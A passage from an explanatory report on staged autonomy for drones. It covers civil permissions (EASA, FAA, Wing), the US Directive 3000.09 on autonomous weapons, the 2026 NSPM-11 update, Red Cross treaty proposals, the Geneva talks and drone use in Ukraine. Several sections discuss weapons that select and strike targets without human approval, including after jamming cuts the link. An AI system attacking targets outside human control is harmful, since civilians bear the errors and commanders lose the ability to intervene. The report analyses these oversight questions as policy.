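The European light UAS operator certificate comes closer to rewarding past performance. It lets an operator approve some of its own operations without applying for each one. The authority grants it mainly on the basis of the organisation's safety management. EASA's guidance allows the authority to begin with narrow privileges and widen them as the operator builds a safety record, and gives six months as an example of the period to review. A small rescue service may find the paperwork too much for one drone, but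 several services could set up a joint operator.

Regulators also widen permission for whole classes of operation as experience accumulates. The FAA describes its policy as "a phased, incremental approach" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The timeline in its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) runs from the first individual exemptions in 2014 through the general rule for small drones in 2016 to the planned rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Trials continue, and a second phase of the agency's BEYOND programme will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to Daleo's *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026).

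American emergency services have benefited from this kind of widening. Zoldi reports that public safety agencies can now get nationwide waivers for flights up to 200 feet above the ground, and in some cases up to 400 feet above infrastructure, even in dense cities. These waivers don't restrict the operator to one area or cap its fleet. An agency new to flying drones could therefore benefit from the experience of others. This is also why many operators feared the new rule. Most of those at the meeting Zoldi describes expected to have to stop their current operations under the proposal.

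#### Wing's permissions

Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is one operator whose permissions grew. In April 2019 it became the first drone company to receive an FAA air carrier certificate. The certificate was for a single-pilot operation, and the press reported at the time that each pilot could fly up to five drones. Wing said its evidence included more than 70,000 test flights and 3,000 deliveries in Australia, and argued that a drone delivery endangered pedestrians less than the same trip by car.

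In October 2019 the FAA gave Wing a standard certificate, which removed its one-pilot limit. In July 2024 the FAA allowed Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace near Dallas without ground observers watching the sky. The companies used shared traffic software to keep their drones apart.

The Australian record helped with the first certificate. If none of the 70,000 test flights had caused a serious injury, they would support a serious-injury rate below about one in 23,000 flights, at least for similar aircraft and conditions. But air carriers also have to satisfy the FAA about their manuals, training and management. The 2024 permission depended on a new safeguard, the traffic software, as well as more years of flying. Wing's history is a poor test of whether a flight record alone is enough to get wider permission, because the company's organisation and technology improved while its record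 grew.

The rescue service could apply for the empty valleys first and log every flight by software version, weather and terrain, so that it can later use the record to support its application for the village route. The FAA's proposed reports would cover flight hours, unplanned landings, lost links and property damage above $500, but its published summary doesn't list drop proposals that a commander refused. The service has to record those refusals itself to inform its decision about the next stage.

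## Military drones: review rules and wartime practice

Civil aviation authorities mainly try to stop drones from hitting people by accident. Because armed drones are meant to hit targets, their reviewers also have to consider who chooses the target and what the software may do after that.

The US rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. They cover only weapons, so unarmed drones are exempt, even if they find targets for others to attack, and so is software that doesn't count as a weapon system.

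### The directive's three categories

The categories depend mostly on who selects the target:

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do during an attack | Closest loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies with the weapon | Human in the loop, for the choice of target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage | Human on the loop |
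| Other autonomous | The weapon | Nothing, or nothing in time | Human out of the loop |

Giving the operator a stop button doesn't make a weapon semi-autonomous if it selects its own targets.

A weapon counts as "semi-autonomous" as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire, and guide the weapon to its target. The category therefore includes decision support, human-authorised action, and missiles that home in on a chosen target after launch.

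That decision can come much earlier than an approval in the rescue service, where the commander's consent to a drop lapses after 30 seconds. The directive sets no such time limit, but it requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator.

An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank doesn't qualify, so a drone told to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley is selecting the targets itself and counts as autonomous. The rescue service's equivalent is permission for a drone to drop a pack to anyone it finds on a snowfield.

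### Judgment without approval

The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't use the phrase "in the loop". Commanders can exercise judgment when they plan an attack, choose the area and time, or decide to activate a weapon. The directive's review criteria refer to judgment in both planning and use. A commander may therefore have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approved the individual strike.

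This leaves room for weapons that have to react within seconds, such as missile defences, but it also makes the requirement hard to test. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same drone complies.

American allies use similar language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Wider British doctrine also mentions "meaningful human control", but says this is achieved through human involvement suited to the context. A drone crew could not tell from any of these phrases whether a person has to approve each strike.

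The directive is more specific about the operator's screen. The screen must clearly show which actions fall to the operator and which to the system, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment with that system. Operators need these things, among others, to make a real decision, but the directive doesn't require the services to measure how often operators catch a mistake.

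### Testing and senior review

Every weapon in the three categories needs realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt and try to deceive it. Once a weapon is in use, the military services must collect data, test changes to it to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features, and watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (putting the weapon into operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

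Before development, reviewers check that the weapon's design allows for appropriate judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that there is a test plan. Before fielding, they check that the tests have taken place, the training works and someone will monitor the weapon in use. Both reviews include a legal review.

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
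- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they target equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same restriction;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Weapons under all four exemptions still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The second exemption appears to cover a system like Patriot in automatic mode. Patriot's record in 2003 is a reason to doubt that supervised defensive weapons need less scrutiny. The exemption is easier to defend on grounds of urgency.

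The directive has some features of a staged programme. An approval covers a particular weapon for particular missions, targets and surroundings, much like a grant of authority. A new version needs both reviews again if its algorithms or intended use differ substantially. The same applies if engineers add an autonomous mode to a weapon that previously attacked only targets chosen by an operator, unless an exemption applies. Senior officials, rather than units in the field, therefore decide whether to remove the operator's choice.

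But the directive doesn't require a weapon to build a record in one stage before it moves to the next. A new drone could go straight into service as an autonomous weapon if it passed both reviews. The directive also doesn't set a maximum error rate. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but doesn't specify them. An outsider who doesn't know those thresholds can't judge how much evidence a weapon needed to pass.

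The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. A wartime programme could therefore skip them when it is under the most pressure to take shortcuts.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 directive seems to remain in force, although the Pentagon could have revised its practice without publishing anything.

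The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update should contain. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", holds commanders accountable, and requires systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone that a supervisor can monitor and stop would meet that definition even if no one approved its actions. The memorandum also blames earlier administrations for slowing AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy", which suggests that the reviews may become lighter.

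Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the memorandum promises rigorous oversight without specifying who would carry it out. It also quoted a warning that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said the update would increase the risk to civilians and demanded an explanation from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

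Congress could make some of the rules harder to change. According to Liang, a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the existing review process into law. Weapons would have to allow supervision and intervention, give their controllers enough data to monitor them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's provisions.

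The Senate text still doesn't require approval of each strike, and the committee encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text's most useful addition is probably the record of target selection. An investigator can't tell from a vehicle's wreckage whether a person chose it as a target, but a log could show this.

Rules also need people to apply them. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that these weapons work as expected against real opponents, but the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds, according to Liang.

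#### Suppliers and the new command

The company that makes the AI could act as a safeguard by insisting on human control. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tried this in early 2026 when it rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". NSPM-11 then directed agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the military from using an AI system it depends on. A reasonable argument for this is that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But limits on autonomy will then depend almost entirely on the government's own rules.

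The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials were still working out its basic arrangements. The Senate committee wanted a similar command to be responsible for training and doctrine. If the new command takes on that work, its instructors may shape what "appropriate" judgment means for a crew more than the directive does.

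### Revised targeting doctrine

Doctrine describes how the military expects to fight, including who starts an attack. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows for more AI in designating targets. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, attributes this to internal documents seen by the news agency Bloomberg.

Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Western reporting, gives more detail. It reports that people initiate actions under the present rules, but that the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's opponents might also require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff replied that the revision followed years of study and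 drew on lessons from a range of situations.

Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its version has passed through a journalist's summary and a translation, so its exact wording is weak evidence. If the account is broadly right, the doctrine describes a possible future move from human in the loop to human on the loop. It doesn't show that the Pentagon has already stopped requiring a human to initiate attacks.

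People can lose influence over targeting even while they keep the formal decision. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the United States carried out precision strikes at a rate it had not reached before in its joint operations with Israel in Iran, and that AI seemingly made this possible. It warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may come to drive human decisions instead of supporting them.

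If software proposes 20 targets an hour and one officer reviews them all, the officer has three minutes for each. At 100 an hour, that falls to 36 seconds. The officer still approves every target, but no longer has time to check whether a building has changed hands since the last photograph.

### What the Red Cross and other states want

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) said in March that the treaty should ban those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. It should also limit the targets, area and operating time of all other autonomous weapons, and confine them to places without civilians or civilian objects. People should be able to supervise these weapons effectively and intervene in time.

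The difference from the American directive is easiest to see in particular cases:

| Case | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An operator chooses a vehicle and the drone completes the attack alone | No senior review | Probably not covered, because a person chose the target |
| A supervised system defends a base against missiles | No senior review | Allowed within limits, away from civilians |
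| A drone chooses military vehicles to attack in an empty desert | Two senior reviews | Allowed within limits, with supervision |
| The same drone does this over a town | Two senior reviews | Not allowed |
| A drone chooses people to attack | Two senior reviews | Banned |

The law of war applies in every case, and the American reviewers might well refuse the last two. But the directive leaves that to their judgment, while the treaty would rule out both cases in advance. The Red Cross proposal doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack either. It would let a drone in the desert select vehicles by itself as long as a supervisor could stop it, so the two positions are closer on targeting equipment than on targeting people.

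Human Rights Watch also campaigns for new law. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) mentions the group's warnings about gaps in accountability. If a drone selects the wrong target by itself, the operator can say that they didn't choose it, the commander that the drone had passed its tests, and the manufacturer that the army used it in the wrong place. The rescue service avoided this problem by naming one person who answers for each grant, but an army at war may be much less willing to name someone publicly.

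States that oppose a treaty give different reasons. According to Jurist, the United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that the law of war already covers these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most participating governments answered that existing law was not designed for machines that decide what to attack. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it.

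#### The Geneva conference

Countries holding these positions met in November 2026 at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

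Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters weakened the wording of their text step by step during the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the result.

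A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument. States put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The Red Cross has the better case on substance, because the experts have already had years to discuss the subject and the new mandate lets any one state block a binding text again. But the result gives supporters a draft they could take to a forum where no state has a veto. A treaty made there would bind only the countries that joined, which might not include Russia or the United States.

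### Practice in Ukraine and Russia

Most drone strikes in Ukraine still take several people. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a typical strike by one first-person-view drone takes three to six. A pilot flies the drone using live video from its camera, someone else monitors the sensor feeds and signs of electronic interference, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack.

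CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. At that scale, an army that needs several trained people for each strike has a strong reason to give software more of the work.

Software that recognises possible targets or helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. These functions belong to the perception stage or to flying the aircraft, and a person still decides whether to attack.

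Ukraine has also built a battlefield system, Delta, that connects its crews. It began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. Developers added functions as soldiers needed them, including live video with AI analysis and a way to keep drones out of each other's path. This growth resembles staged autonomy in some ways, since each function had users before the next arrived. But CSIS doesn't report what evidence, if any, was required before a function took on more of a decision.

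#### Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy

CSIS contradicts itself on whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous systems. It says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone can receive a goal, plan its route, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it, all on board. Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, according to CSIS. Later in the same paper, CSIS says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

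The two statements most likely differ because they use different standards. Under the American directive, a drone is autonomous if it can select and attack a target without further help after someone activates it. It needn't plan the whole mission, so a drone that a crew sends to a particular area could meet that definition and still fall well short of end-to-end autonomy.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports activists' view that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones, but not widely. Activists have a reason to draw attention to such weapons, so their statement that use is still limited is more believable. The evidence as a whole suggests that a few drones have probably selected and struck targets alone, and that people still choose the targets in nearly all strikes. It is too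 weak to show how many drones have done this or how often they chose correctly.

#### How jamming puts pressure on approval

A remotely piloted drone depends on its radio link. If the enemy jams the link, or a hill blocks it, the pilot can no longer see the target or approve an attack. When the rescue drone loses its link, the safe response is to keep the pack and fly home. An army that follows the same rule loses the attack and often the drone, and the enemy can stop any attack that needs the pilot's approval just by jamming the link.

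Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them before anyone can approve an attack. (All these numbers are imaginary.) If the drones need approval, at most 40 attacks can go ahead. Now suppose the unit lets the other 60 continue alone, and they choose the right target 80% of the time:

| Rule after the link fails | Attacks on the right target | Attacks on the wrong target |
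|---|---|---|
| Abandon the attack | 40 | 0 |
| Let the software choose | 88 | 12 |

The table assumes that people never approve a wrong target, which overstates their accuracy. It still shows why the temptation exists, because a commander who counts successful attacks sees the number more than double. The 12 mistakes, which might include hitting an ambulance or the unit's own vehicles, are harder to count because the jammed drones can't send back pictures of what they hit.

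That lack of pictures also undermines the case for moving to the next stage, because the army learns least about the flights on which the software acted alone. A second drone might film the result if its own link still worked. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the first drone hit the right truck. Results from flights with a working link aren't a good substitute, since jamming may coincide with smoke, decoys and other conditions that make targets harder to recognise.

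Drones can attack despite jamming without being fully autonomous. An operator can select a target while the link still works, and the drone can complete the attack after losing it. The directive classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. But the approval is older by the time the drone strikes, and with the link down, nobody can call the drone off if a family gets out of a car beside the target a minute after the operator chose it. As with a rescue drop, the approval should expire, and the drone should abort if it can no longer match its sensor data to the target the operator selected.

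Armies can also improve the link, for example by using connections that are harder to jam. This keeps people in the decision without requiring them to decide earlier. The approval stage is worth keeping only if it works in the conditions the army will face, so an army that wants human approval has to invest in the link as seriously as in the software.

### Software as part of the weapon

CSIS argues that the American definition of "autonomous weapon system" focuses on the wrong object. People tend to apply the term to the drone, but the important decisions increasingly happen in the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and selects which drone attacks. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

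That would close one gap. If a central program selected a target and ordered a simple drone to attack it, a reviewer who looked only at the drone might find nothing autonomous about it.

The proposal would have less effect on software that recommends targets, which is already widely used. If an officer approves each target, the software doesn't engage anything "without further intervention", so CSIS's new definition wouldn't cover it. Yet CSIS also says the change would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader. A program that ranks 200 buildings and shows an officer the top ten strongly influences which are hit, even if the officer approves every strike.

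The House version of the 2027 defence bill comes closer to dealing with this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, called that a "big change". The extension could also lead to many more reviews, since nearly all planning software might affect an attack in some way.

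Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the present definitions over replacing them. A modest update could get most of the benefit by naming the functions that need review, just as a level of autonomy can be tied to named functions. Software that selects or ranks targets would need testing for the targets it leaves out as well as those it proposes, but software that schedules fuel deliveries would not need such testing.

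### The cost of delay

CSIS also argues that waiting is dangerous: "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Russia is gaining experience with every attack, and the United States can't match that by deliberating. People are also expensive and vulnerable in battle, and losing a crewed aircraft can require a rescue that losing an uncrewed one wouldn't. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the effort to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

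Some of this is convincing. An army that never tests autonomous software in peacetime may rush it into service once a war begins, with less evidence and more reason to ignore bad results. Delay can also lead to the deaths of soldiers whom a machine could have replaced.

But not all of these drawbacks are arguments against human approval. A pilot in a remote control station can't be shot down, so the F-15E example supports using uncrewed aircraft, whether a person or software chooses their targets. CSIS partly contradicts the statement that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems, which weakens the claim about Russian experience. An army also learns little from experience if it can't find out what its drones hit.

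CSIS recommends a cautious approach in which the military begins experiments in training and exercises, which the United States controls, and analyses how the software behaves and fails "as autonomy is progressively expanded". This is close to staged autonomy, and an army can do it without letting any drone attack unapproved targets. It could start with shadow running on ordinary missions, comparing the software's choice of target with the crew's. Armies that already have three to six people behind each strike are well placed to make that comparison.

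Supporters of a treaty argue that it is urgent. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador to the Geneva talks, said that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", and campaigners fear that these weapons will soon be too common to regulate. An army that has organised its units around drones that need no approval would have to find and train thousands of operators to go back. That might be close to impossible in wartime, even though a single rescue drone's authority can be withdrawn with a phone call.

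Binding rules also have an advantage over national policy, which a government can waive when it is losing. The objection that an enemy might ignore the rules and gain an advantage is serious for weapons that attack equipment at high speed, where a few seconds can decide the outcome and even the Red Cross would permit some autonomy. It is much weaker for drones that hunt individual people, because errors kill civilians directly and an army can often wait for an operator to look. A ban on these drones would still allow the faster defences that armies most need, and testing could continue on everything else.
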